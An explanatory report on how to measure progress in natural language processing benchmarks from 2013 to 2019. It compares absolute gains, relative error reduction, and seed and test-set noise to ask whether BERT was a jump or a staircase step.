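# Metrics for judging whether progress in language processing from 2013 to 2019 was a jump or a staircase

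## The record from 2013 to 2019: benchmarks, systems and scores

Natural language processing is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including programs that translate it, answer questions about it or sort it into categories. In 2013 a typical system was a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, not from hand-written rules) designed for one task, and its main outside help was a ready-made set of numerical codes for words. By 2019 the leading systems were large general networks that had first learned from ordinary text and then needed only light adaptation to each task. The best known of these is Google's BERT, released in October 2018, which beat the previous best scores on many tests.

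People still disagree about whether BERT was a sudden jump or one more step on a staircase. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, because there are several reasonable ways to calculate progress from two scores, and they can give different results.

### How a language test produces a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of items with agreed answers and a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems from different places and years. Researchers usually train a system on one part of the items (the training set), choose its settings on a second (the development set), and report its score on a third (the test set), which they don't use for training or choosing settings. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, chose the learning rate for each task on the development set. Because training the large model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, they trained it several times on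 those and kept the run that scored best on the development set. They then submitted one set of test answers per model to the GLUE benchmark's scoring server.

Accuracy is the percentage of items a system gets right. F1 combines precision, the share of the items the system marked that were correct, and recall, the share of the items it should have marked that it found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

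In reading tests, F1 gives partial credit. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system answers "monsoon trough", both of the system's words are correct, so precision is 1. The scoring rule ignores articles, so the system has found two of the four reference words. Recall is therefore 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. Under exact match, which is stricter, the same answer scores 0.

The Matthews correlation is for yes/no tasks in which one answer is much commoner than the other. With TP and TN for correct yeses and noes, and FP and FN for wrong ones, it is

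(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0. If 70 of 100 sentences are grammatical, and a system correctly labels 63 of those and 15 of the 30 ungrammatical ones, its accuracy is 78% but its Matthews correlation is only 0.44. Benchmark tables multiply the correlation by 100, so it looks like the accuracies listed beside it.

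### From word vectors to pretrained networks

Pretraining means training a network on a general task with plentiful data before training it on the task one actually cares about. The general task is usually some form of predicting words from their surroundings. Text supplies its own answers there, so nobody has to label anything. (Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, comes from the same exercise.)

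The early versions pretrained only representations of individual words. word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) gave each word one fixed vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. "Bank" had the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a financial institution. CoVe (2017) made the vector depend on the sentence by reusing part of a network trained to translate English into German. ELMo, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), did this without translated text. They trained one language model to read forwards and another to read backwards over about 30 million sentences, combined the internal states of both into a vector for each word, and fed the vectors to the existing network for each task.

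ULMFiT (January 2018) fine-tuned the whole pretrained language model, adjusting all of it to the new task, whereas ELMo supplied extra inputs to a separate network. OpenAI's GPT (June 2018) also used fine-tuning, but with a Transformer, a 2017 design in which each position in a text can draw directly on other positions. In GPT, each position could draw only on those to its left. BERT (October 2018) removed that restriction. Its training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage, hides most of them, and trains the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. Devlin and colleagues built one version the same size as GPT, with 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and a larger one, BERT-large, with 340 million, which produced the famous scores.

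Several successors to BERT appeared in 2019. In January, *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Liu, He and colleagues) introduced MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained further on many labelled tasks at once. In April, the same group published *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding*, which used groups of MT-DNNs as teachers and trained a single network to reproduce their graded answers. *XLNet* (June) trained a network to predict words in many different orders, so that it used context from both sides without hiding any words. RoBERTa (July) kept BERT's design but trained it for longer on more text. T5 (October) recast every task as turning one piece of text into another.

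### The tests

SST-2 tests whether a system can classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Richard Socher and colleagues published in 2013.

In the entailment tests SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), a system must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, each starting from a photo caption, and MultiNLI draws on ten kinds of source, including fiction, transcribed speech and government reports. MultiNLI has two test sections, and scores here are for the "matched" one, whose genres also appear in the training data.

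SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a reading test with more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a stretch of words in the accompanying passage. Most published results use version 1.1.

SWAG (2018) gives the system a sentence and four possible continuations, and asks for the most plausible. Blind guessing would score 25%.

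*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets in April 2018: one on grammatical acceptability (CoLA, scored by Matthews correlation), one on sentiment (SST-2), three on whether two sentences mean the same or nearly the same, and four on inference, including MultiNLI and a small textual-entailment set called RTE. The GLUE score is the average of the nine task scores, after averaging the two metrics for any task that has two. By mid-2019 the top score had passed the human baseline, an estimate of how well non-experts do, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder replacement. It took only a little longer for a system to pass the human baseline on SuperGLUE. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports a score of 90.3 for Microsoft's DeBERTa, against a baseline of 89.8.

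These six tests overlap, so good scores on all six are not six independent results. SST-2 and MultiNLI are two of GLUE's nine tasks, and a third, QNLI, reuses SQuAD's questions.

### The scores

One of the last GLUE entries below comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), a study of human performance on the benchmark. The paper lists an MT-DNN system as "BigBird", which is unrelated to the later model of that name. Where a result has no exact date, the table gives the date of the system or of the paper that reports it.

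| Test and measure | Date | System | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 2013 | Recursive neural network | 85.4 | Socher and colleagues |
| | April 2018 | Recurrent network with ELMo and attention | 90.4 | Wang and colleagues (GLUE) |
| | before GPT | Best earlier system | 93.2 | Devlin and colleagues |
| | June 2018 | GPT | 91.3 | Devlin and colleagues |
| | October 2018 | BERT-large | 94.9 | Devlin and colleagues |
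| | February 2019 | MT-DNN | 95.6 | Liu and colleagues (first paper) |
| SNLI, accuracy | 2017 | Best single system before ELMo | 88.6 | Peters and colleagues |
| | early 2018 | ELMo added to an existing network | 88.7 | Peters and colleagues |
| | January 2019 | MT-DNN | 91.6 | Liu and colleagues (first paper) |
| MultiNLI matched, accuracy | before GPT | Best earlier system | 80.6 | Devlin and colleagues |
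| | June 2018 | GPT | 82.1 | Devlin and colleagues |
| | October 2018 | BERT-large | 86.7 | Devlin and colleagues |
| | May 2019 | MT-DNN ("BigBird") | 87.9 | Nangia and Bowman |
| SQuAD, F1 | mid-2016 | Logistic regression (version 1.0) | 51.0 | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| | autumn 2016 | Wang and Jiang's neural network | 70.3 | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| | November 2017 | ELMo, single model | 85.8 | Peters and colleagues |
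| | November 2017 | ELMo, 11 models combined | 87.4 | Peters and colleagues |
| | October 2018 | BERT-large, single model, extra data | 91.8 | Devlin and colleagues |
| | October 2018 | BERT-large, 7 models combined, extra data | 93.2 | Devlin and colleagues |
| SWAG, accuracy | 2018 | ESIM with GloVe | 52.7 | Devlin and colleagues |
| | 2018 | ESIM with ELMo | 59.2 | Devlin and colleagues |
| | 2018 | GPT | 78.0 | Devlin and colleagues |
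| | October 2018 | BERT-large | 86.3 | Devlin and colleagues |
| GLUE score | April 2018 | Recurrent network with ELMo and attention | 70.0 | Wang and colleagues (GLUE) |
| | June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 | Devlin and colleagues |
| | October 2018 | BERT-large | 80.5 | Devlin and colleagues |
| | November 2018 | GPT with an extra training stage | 76.9 | Liu and colleagues (second paper) |
| | 25 February 2019 | MT-DNN | 82.7 | Liu and colleagues (first paper) |
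| | 1 April 2019 | MT-DNN, second version | 83.7 | Liu and colleagues (second paper) |
| | 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN ("BigBird") | 83.9 | Nangia and Bowman |
| | early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 | Wang and colleagues (SuperGLUE) |

(ESIM is an entailment network from before the pretraining era, which the makers of SWAG used as a baseline.)

The first and last SQuAD scores are not directly comparable. The 51.0 comes from one simple statistical model on version 1.0 of the data, though Rajpurkar and colleagues note that results on the two versions are similar. The 93.2 comes from an ensemble of seven BERT models with additional training on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset. A single BERT model's score of 91.8 is a fairer match for the single-model results of earlier years, though it also includes the TriviaQA training.

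Nangia and Bowman cite the first MT-DNN paper for the 83.9 on GLUE, but the individual scores in that row appear to be those of the second version. Both the row and the second version have 65.4 on CoLA and 85.1 on RTE, while the first version had 62.5 and 81.4 in February. Nangia and Bowman also give 82.9 for the same system at one point in their text, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the nine task scores in their table average 83.9 (the author's calculation).

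Even BERT and the launch baseline have more than one published GLUE score. Wang and colleagues give BERT 80.2 in the SuperGLUE paper, not 80.5. The launch system appears at 70.0 in most places, but at 70.5 in the first MT-DNN paper. These small differences matter only when the step being judged is also small. The main results table in the BERT paper can mislead more. It lists BERT-large at 82.1, an average that leaves out WNLI, a small pronoun-resolution task that Devlin and colleagues considered faulty. Comparing 82.1 with GPT's official 72.8 would overstate BERT's gain by 1.6 points (again the author's arithmetic); GPT's average without WNLI is 75.1.

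In order of date, the record score on GLUE went straight from 72.8 to BERT's 80.5. The rise looks like a fairly even staircase in Liu and colleagues' second paper because it lists the leaderboard from lowest score to highest: 70.0, 72.8, 76.9, 80.5, 82.2, and so on. The 76.9 belongs to a version of GPT that had an additional round of training on a large labelled task before the final one. The paper reporting that score dates from November 2018, the month after BERT, so 76.9 was never the record.

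### How far back each series goes

Only the sentiment treebank covers the whole period. SNLI starts in 2015, SQuAD in 2016, and MultiNLI, SWAG and GLUE in 2018. This makes it hard to judge whether 2018 was unusual. The table has only two GLUE scores from before BERT, about two months apart. The SWAG record is even more limited. All four of its scores date from the same year, so the rise from 52.7 to 86.3 reflects differences between methods far more than change over the years.

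In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues extended the benchmark's record backwards by testing some older methods on it. A plain average of GloVe vectors scored 58.9. Skip-Thought, a sentence encoder from 2015, scored 61.3, and InferSent, from 2017, scored 63.9. That looks like a slow and steady climb before 2018. I would give it only a little weight, since these are general-purpose encoders with a simple classifier on top, and a team trying to win GLUE in 2015 would presumably have built something better.

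SST-2 scores span all six years, but they had little room to rise. The first was already 85.4, which left only 14.6 points for improvement. Not every famous system set a new high. GPT, for example, scored 91.3, below the 93.2 that an earlier system had reached.

### Jump or staircase

With the record laid out, the question can be put more exactly. A jump is one result that moves a score much further than the preceding trend would have moved it in the same time. A staircase is a series of steps of comparable size, none of which stands out from the trend. The question is which of these descriptions fits the scores around October 2018, and there are four common ways of sizing up a step:

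- Absolute points: the new score minus the old one, on a scale of 0 to 100.
- Relative error reduction: the share of the old system's errors that the new system removes.
- Fraction of the gap closed: how much of the distance from a chosen starting score, the floor, to the human baseline a system has covered.
- Years-of-progress equivalents: the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain.

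Only the last of these uses the date column. The other three give the size of a step and leave the reader to compare it with the trend. None of the four defines how far "much further" is, so two people can agree on every number above and still disagree about whether a step was a jump.

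## Absolute points: what is averaged and what it is compared with

The absolute gain is the new score minus the old one. On a test that counts right answers, GPT scored 82.1 on MultiNLI and BERT scored 86.7, so BERT got a net 4.6 more sentence pairs right per hundred, though it may have missed some that GPT got right. The absolute gain gives a point near the top of the scale the same weight as a point in the middle, while relative error reduction and log-odds give the point near the top more weight.

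The GLUE score rose by 2.8 points from the launch baseline to GPT, by 7.7 from GPT to BERT, and by 3.4 from BERT to the MT-DNN system of May 2019. BERT's gain is more than twice either of the other two, which is the simplest argument for calling it a jump. If anything, the comparison favours MT-DNN, because its 3.4 points combine three submissions over seven months, with gains of 2.2, 1.0 and 0.2.

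In their abstract, Devlin and colleagues report four gains for BERT: 7.7 points on GLUE, 5.1 on SQuAD 2.0 (a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer), 4.6 on MultiNLI and 1.5 on SQuAD 1.1. The largest is about five times the smallest. Some of that spread comes from the tests, but much of it depends on which earlier score one subtracts.

### The choice of earlier score

The BERT paper's averages, which exclude the small pronoun task WNLI, look much more like a staircase than the official scores do when both are sorted in ascending order.

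| Row in the BERT paper | Average without WNLI | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with ELMo and attention | 71.0 | |
| Best earlier result on each task | 74.0 | +3.0 |
| GPT | 75.1 | +1.1 |
| BERT-base | 79.6 | +4.5 |
| BERT-large | 82.1 | +2.5 |

The 74.0 row combines the best earlier result on each task, usually from a network designed for that task alone, so no single system scored 74.0. GPT gained only 1.1 points over this composite but 4.1 over the ELMo system, which used one network for all the tasks. The composite is the right baseline for judging how well anyone could do each task before GPT, and the ELMo system is the right one for judging how good general-purpose systems were. Switching between them is misleading. With single systems as baselines, GPT gained 4.1 points over the ELMo system and BERT gained 7.0 over GPT. With the composite as the baseline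 for both, the gains are 1.1 and 8.1, which makes BERT look far more exceptional even though its score is the same.

Counting BERT-base as a step splits BERT's 7.0 points into 4.5 and 2.5. BERT-base is the same size as GPT, so the split suggests that nearly two-thirds of the gain came from the new training method and the larger body of pretraining text, and the rest from a bigger network. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT in six sizes, which scored 77.9, 80.6, 81.9, 84.4, 85.7 and 86.6 on MultiNLI's development set, with no increment larger than 2.7. If Google had released those networks one at a time over two years, the record would have looked like a staircase. But a jump is defined by when results arrive, and Google released the two main versions together, so the 7.0 points still count as one step, even though the split helps to explain them.

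SWAG supports the opposite conclusion from GLUE. Adding ELMo to the baseline network raised its score by 6.5 points, GPT raised the best score by another 18.8, and BERT by another 8.3. The BERT paper reports BERT's 27.1-point lead over the ELMo system before its lead over GPT, but GPT accounts for more than two-thirds of the 27.1 points. If there was a jump on SWAG, it came with GPT, although the ELMo system was only a baseline that few people had yet tried to beat.

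On SST-2, where GPT had fallen short of the record, BERT beat GPT by 3.6 points but the best earlier result by only 1.7.

SQuAD 1.1 offers the widest choice of comparisons. The headline gain of 1.5 compares an ensemble of seven BERT models (93.2) with the best ensemble on the public leaderboard (91.7), which had no up-to-date published description. Against the best ensemble in a published paper (88.5), the gain would be 4.7. A single BERT model beat the single ELMo system by 6.0. Carelessly comparing the BERT ensemble with the single ELMo system would give 7.4. Devlin and colleagues chose the strictest comparison for their abstract, which is partly why the headline gain is small.

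### What the GLUE score adds together

Wang and colleagues' GLUE score averages nine tasks that use different measures: accuracy for most, accuracy and F1 for two of the paraphrase tasks, a Matthews correlation for CoLA, and two other correlations for a task in which systems rate how similar two sentences are. A one-point gain therefore doesn't mean one more right answer in a hundred. The same set of answers can also produce different gains on different measures. On Quora Question Pairs, where a system decides whether two questions mean the same, BERT beat the launch baseline by 5.0 points in accuracy and 9.0 points in F1.

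The equal weighting of tasks matters more. RTE, the small entailment task, has about 2,500 training examples and MultiNLI has about 392,000, yet each counts for one-ninth of the GLUE score. The test sets also differ in size, so one extra right answer on WNLI, which has fewer than 150 test items, adds as much to the score as roughly 2,700 extra right answers on Quora Question Pairs. That last figure is the author's estimate and assumes that F1 rises in step with accuracy.

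BERT gained most on two of the small tasks, with 15.1 points on CoLA and 14.1 on RTE. Together these supply 47% of its gain over GPT in the BERT paper's table. On the remaining tasks, by this report's calculation, BERT's average gain over GPT is 4.8 points and GPT's over the ELMo system is 4.2, so the two steps are nearly equal. This result needs caution, because dropping any system's two best tasks will shrink its lead. The weight given to small tasks was also deliberate. Wang and colleagues included tasks with little training data to reward systems that apply knowledge learned elsewhere, as BERT did on those tasks. Still, the calculation shows that BERT's 7.7-point gain largely reflects learning from small datasets.

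The same applies even more to the next step, from BERT to MT-DNN. In the task scores that Nangia and Bowman list, RTE rose by 15.0 points, which accounts for half of the 3.4-point rise in the GLUE score. They suggest that MT-DNN's RTE classifier benefited from training jointly on MultiNLI, a closely related task with far more data. GLUE's organisers also revised the QNLI task between the two results, which accounts for about another 0.2 points, since BERT itself scores 1.6 points higher on the revised version.

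WNLI also distorts the record. About 65% of its test items have the same answer, so giving that answer every time scores 65.1. None of the launch baselines beat this, so Wang and colleagues replaced the systems' predictions with the constant answer. BERT and MT-DNN also score exactly 65.1. GPT seems to have done worse. The BERT paper doesn't report its WNLI score, but working back from its official GLUE score of 72.8 gives about 54, assuming that the accuracies and correlations the paper also omits bore their usual relation to the scores it reports. If GPT's makers had submitted the constant answer too, its GLUE score would have been about 74.0. The first two steps would then have been 4.0 and 6.5 instead of 2.8 and 7.7, so over a point of BERT's apparent jump may be due to WNLI, where it only matched the constant answer. BERT's step would still be larger than GPT's, but about 1.6 times as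 large instead of 2.75 times.

### Luck in training

Fine-tuning involves chance because the software gives the network's final layer random starting values and shuffles the training examples. A number called the seed controls both. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the seeds. They made 625 runs on each of three small tasks (RTE, CoLA and the news-paraphrase task MRPC) and 225 on SST-2.

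| Task | Higher of two earlier published BERT scores | Best run in Dodge and colleagues | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | 62.1 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| MRPC | 90.7 | 91.4 | 6.1 |
| SST-2 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.3 |

The standard deviations on the small tasks are large partly because some runs failed completely and scored close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. A careful team would discard those runs. The best scores are probably also slightly inflated, because Dodge and colleagues selected and measured them on the same validation items, and RTE has only 277 of them. Even so, chance alone raised BERT above XLNet's published validation scores on CoLA and MRPC.

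If all four improvements carried over to the test set, they would add about 1.7 points to the GLUE score (the author's calculation). That is more than half of the step from the launch baseline to GPT and half of the step from BERT to MT-DNN, but less than a quarter of the step to BERT. The 1.7 points are also close to a worst case for these tasks, because the competing teams selected their runs too. Wang and colleagues kept the best of three runs for each launch baseline. Devlin and colleagues don't say how many runs of BERT-large they chose from. In the experiment by Dodge and colleagues, the best score was still rising after hundreds of runs, so a best score is hard to interpret without the number of runs.

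Later systems have the same problem. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. The standard deviation was only 0.07 points on Quora Question Pairs and 0.16 on QNLI, which have plenty of training data. It was 0.93 on MRPC and 18.2 on SuperGLUE's version of RTE, where at least one run must have collapsed.

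Averaging over tasks reduces the variation in scores but does not remove it. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compared three fixed networks under two fine-tuning seeds. Changing only the seed moved the mean of seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks by 0.4 to 0.6 points and reversed the order of two of the networks. Two seeds are too few to estimate the spread well, but they are enough to make a GLUE lead of half a point look doubtful.

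Combining several models raises scores by using more computing power. On SQuAD 1.1, combining seven BERT models scored 1.4 points more than using one, and combining 11 ELMo models had added 1.6. Either figure is about as large as BERT's headline gain on that test. The GPT and BERT results on GLUE are easier to compare in this respect, because both entries used one model per task.

### Luck in the test items

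Retraining a system can't show whether it happened to suit the particular test questions. Suppose one system gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each would give the same answers every time. Luck in training can't explain the difference, but another hundred questions could easily reverse their order. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses this example to distinguish data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the system and its training.

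In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) asked how large an improvement must be for GLUE's test sets to detect it. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will find a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually want at least 80%. When two systems take the same test, power also depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Card and colleagues used 119 published comparisons and the test answers of ten strong systems to estimate the typical gain and overlap between systems. They then calculated the smallest gain that each test set could detect with 80% power. At the accuracy levels of May 2020, it was 5.3 points on WNLI, 1.6 on MRPC, 1.2 on RTE, 1.0 on SST-2, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 0.1 on Quora Question Pairs.

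On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the average claimed improvement was smaller than that. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all the improvements they examined had adequate power and about 51% would have passed a significance test. Small tests also tend to exaggerate the gains that pass, because passing often takes some luck. Card and colleagues call BERT "rare transformative work", an exception to the usual small improvements.

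Their thresholds are a little low for 2018, when systems made more errors and disagreed more often. A rule of thumb from Wang can fill the gap. If the earlier system has a proportion *p* of *N* items right, the standard error of the difference between two systems (the typical size of the chance variation in it) is roughly

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*]

Wang derived the rule from modern language models, so using it on systems from 2018 is an extrapolation, though it seems safe. A gain must be about 2.8 standard errors to be detected with 80% power. When the author applied the rule to the 2020 accuracies, the resulting thresholds were never lower than those Card and colleagues give for GLUE's test sets, and at most 17% higher.

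### Which steps exceed the noise

The table applies the rule to the recorded results. A gain of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to be due to the choice of test items. The author did all the calculations, treating correlations and F1 scores in the GLUE rows as accuracies, which makes those rows rougher than the others.

| Step | Gain | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
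| MultiNLI, best earlier system to GPT | 1.5 | 0.40 | 3.8 |
| MultiNLI, GPT to BERT | 4.6 | 0.39 | 12 |
| MultiNLI, BERT to MT-DNN | 1.2 | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| SST-2, best earlier system to BERT | 1.7 | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| SST-2, BERT to MT-DNN | 0.7 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| GLUE, launch baseline to GPT | 2.8 | 0.5 | 5 |
| GLUE, GPT to BERT | 7.7 | 0.5 | 14 |
| GLUE, BERT to MT-DNN | 3.4 | 0.25 | 14 |

WNLI causes most of the uncertainty in the first two GLUE rows. It adds none to the last row, assuming BERT and MT-DNN both gave the constant answer.

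All three GLUE steps are therefore larger than the differences that the choice of test items would produce, and larger than the 1.7 points that an extreme search over seeds might add. The smaller steps within the last one are less certain. MT-DNN's first gain of 2.2 points over BERT looks real, but the next gain of 1.0 is only about twice what changing the seed can produce, and the final 0.2 is well within the noise. ELMo's gain of 0.1 on SNLI is also well within the noise. The gain of 0.7 on SST-2 could easily be chance, and MT-DNN's gain of 4.9 points on CoLA is smaller than the one Dodge and colleagues found for BERT by changing seeds.

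BERT's step on GLUE is at least 4.3 points larger than the neighbouring steps, a difference too large for noise to explain. The choice of tasks and of the earlier score can explain much more of it. If GPT is scored as though it gave the same answer to every WNLI question, the difference between BERT's step and GPT's falls from 4.9 points to about 2.5. Leaving out CoLA and RTE as well would reduce it to about half a point.

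## Relative error reduction and log-odds

A system that improves from 98% to 99% on a test has halved its mistakes. A system that improves from 50% to 51% makes almost as many mistakes as before, even though it also gained one point. Relative error reduction captures this difference by dividing the gain by the errors that were left to remove:

relative error reduction = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

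Going from 98% to 99% removes 50% of the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes 2%. The main argument for relative error reduction is that high scores leave little room for improvement, so gains in points have to shrink as a test gets older, even if researchers keep improving their systems at the same pace. The measure also fits some practical uses, such as correcting a system's mistakes by hand, where the first improvement halves the work and the second barely reduces it. But halving the errors counts equally at every score, which may be wrong if the last few errors are the hardest to remove.

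BERT's four headline gains ranged from 1.5 to 7.7 points, but they are much more alike when measured as relative error reductions. By the author's calculation, these are 28% on GLUE, 26% on MultiNLI, 23% on SQuAD 2.0 and 18% on SQuAD 1.1. The gain on SQuAD 1.1 was small in points mainly because the best earlier ensemble already scored 91.7.

The scoring rule can affect relative error reduction more than it affects the gain in points. Devlin and colleagues report that BERT's ensemble beat an earlier ensemble on SQuAD 1.1 by 1.5 points in F1 and 1.4 in exact match. The relative error reductions are further apart, at 18% and 10%, because exact match gives no partial credit, which left the earlier ensemble further from 100.

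### Why successive reductions multiply

If one system removes 20% of the errors and its successor removes 20% of the rest, the two together have removed 36%, not 40%. In general, after reductions r₁, r₂ and so on,

remaining error = starting error × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × …

On SST-2, the best system before GPT made 53% fewer errors than the 2013 network. BERT made 25% fewer than that system, and MT-DNN made 14% fewer than BERT. Together, these reductions cut the error rate by 70%, from 14.6% to 4.4%. Adding the three percentages would give 92%, so the total has to be calculated by multiplying the fractions of errors that remained at each step (0.466 × 0.75 × 0.863 = 0.30).

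Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If researchers remove the same share r of the errors every year, then after t years

ln(error) = ln(starting error) + t × ln(1 − r)

Removing the same share of errors each year gives a straight line on a graph of log error against time. An even staircase on this measure has steps that shrink in points. With 20% of errors removed each year, a score of 80 rises to 84, 87.2, 89.8 and 91.8. A record of 80, 85, 90 and 95 is even in points, but its steps remove 25%, 33% and 50% of the errors. A reader could fairly describe that record as a staircase or as progress that was speeding up, depending on the measure.

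### ELMo's gains against two baselines

Peters and colleagues reported both measures when they introduced ELMo. They compared each result with their own baseline, the same network without ELMo. The last column below, calculated for this report, uses the best earlier single system as the baseline instead.

| Task | Best earlier system | Own baseline | With ELMo | Gain over own baseline | Errors removed, own baseline | Errors removed, best earlier system |
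|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 4.7 | 24.9% | 9.0% |
| SNLI | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 0.7 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 3.2 | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| Coreference | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 3.2 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Named-entity recognition | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 2.06 | 21% | 3.6% |
| SST-5 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 6.8% | 2.2% |

Semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom) and coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) both gained 3.2 points. Errors fell by 17.2% for semantic roles but only 9.8% for coreference, which started from a much lower score. Named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations) gained only 2.06 points, but its errors fell by 21%. SST-5, the five-class version of the sentiment treebank, had the largest gain of the four, at 3.3 points, and the smallest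 relative error reduction, at 6.8%.

Peters and colleagues summarise the reductions as 6–20%, although two of the figures in their own table are higher than that.

Comparing ELMo with the baselines in its own paper shows what it adds to a network. The best earlier system is a better comparison for judging whether ELMo was a jump, because a jump is a departure from earlier results. On SQuAD, the baseline was 3.3 points below the best earlier system, and measuring against that system instead cuts ELMo's relative error reduction from 24.9% to 9%. For named entity recognition, it falls even more steeply, from 21% to 3.6%. The coreference figure doesn't change, because the baseline was the best earlier system on that task.

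Relative reductions near the top of the scale also look more precise than they are. MT-DNN's gain of 0.7 points over BERT on SST-2 had a standard error of about 0.52 points. Dividing both by BERT's error rate of 5.1% gives a reduction of 14% with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The evidence for a real improvement is just as weak, but "14% fewer errors" sounds more impressive than "0.7 points".

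### Smith's figures for BERT

In *Contextual Word Representations*, an introduction to word vectors for a wide audience, Smith (2020) describes progress mainly through relative error reductions. For ELMo, Smith gives reductions of 9% on SQuAD, 16% on semantic role labeling, 4% on named entity recognition and 10% on coreference. These match the last column of the table, so Smith evidently used the best earlier systems as baselines.

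The figures for BERT are harder to reproduce. Smith credits BERT with a further 45% error reduction relative to ELMo on SQuAD and 7% on semantic role labelling. For SWAG, Smith gives reductions of 5% for ELMo over ordinary word vectors and another 66% for BERT over ELMo.

The 45% corresponds to a rise from 85.8 to 92.2. Both numbers appear as development-set scores in the first version of the BERT paper, which is probably where Smith found them. But Peters and colleagues report 85.8 as a test score, and it belongs to a single system, while 92.2 belongs to an ensemble of seven BERT models with extra training data. These mismatches make little difference, since comparing single systems on the test set gives 42% and comparing ensembles gives 46%. The choice of ELMo as the baseline matters far more, because other systems had overtaken it by October 2018. Compared with the best ensemble of that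 month, BERT made 18% fewer errors.

The 7% seems to belong to a different task. Devlin and colleagues didn't test BERT on semantic role labelling, but they tested it on named entities, where it scored 92.8 against ELMo's 92.2, cutting the error by 7% to 8%. A separate experiment suggests that BERT's advantage on semantic roles was larger. In *What Do You Learn from Context?* (2019), Tenney, Xia and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal states of ELMo and BERT without adjusting the networks. BERT-large scored 92.3 on semantic roles and ELMo 90.1, an error reduction of 22%. That figure can't directly replace Smith's, because the task was easier than the one a full system faces: the classifiers were given the relevant phrases and only had to label them.

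On SWAG, the rise in accuracy from 59.2% to 86.3% does remove 66% of the errors. The earlier rise from 52.7% to 59.2% removes 14%, not 5%, at least by the scores in the BERT paper. The 66% is BERT's reduction relative to the ELMo system, and it leaves out the intermediate step of GPT, which is missing from the SWAG results in the first version of the paper. GPT had already removed 46% of the ELMo system's errors, and BERT removed 38% of GPT's.

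### ULMFiT's 18–24%

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, claim that ULMFiT reduced error by 18–24% "on the majority of datasets". They tested it on six: IMDb and two versions of Yelp for review sentiment, AG and DBpedia for topics, and TREC-6 for question types. Their results are error rates, so lower is better. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

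| Dataset | Best earlier error rate | ULMFiT's error rate | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 6.57 | 5.01 | 1.56 | 23.7% |
| IMDb | 5.9 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 22.0% |
| Yelp, two classes | 2.64 | 2.16 | 0.48 | 18.2% |
| TREC-6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 7.7% |
| DBpedia | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 4.8% |
| Yelp, five classes | 30.58 | 29.98 | 0.60 | 2.0% |

The claim holds for three of the six datasets. No gain in the table exceeds 1.6 points. The five-class version of Yelp gained more points than the other version, but its relative error reduction was only a ninth as large. On TREC-6, the 7.7% reduction comes from one or two questions in a test of 500, and Howard and Ruder say the improvement isn't statistically significant.

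More than half of the reduction on IMDb comes from combining two models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. A single ULMFiT model had an error rate of 5.30%, only 10% below the earlier record. Howard and Ruder also report a 43.9% reduction on IMDb, but this is relative to CoVe, which was well behind the best earlier system.

ULMFiT was still a substantial step, though its gains in percentage points alone don't show it. It removed about a fifth of the errors on three established tests, mostly with the same settings, and it came nine months before BERT.

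### The three steps on GLUE

The three GLUE steps of 2.8, 7.7 and 3.4 points become relative error reductions of 9%, 28% and 17% (the author's calculation). BERT's step is still the largest, but it is now 1.6 times the MT-DNN step after it, down from 2.3 times in points. It is 3.0 times the GPT step before it, up slightly from 2.75. If GPT's makers had submitted the constant answer on WNLI, the first two reductions would be about 13% and 25%.

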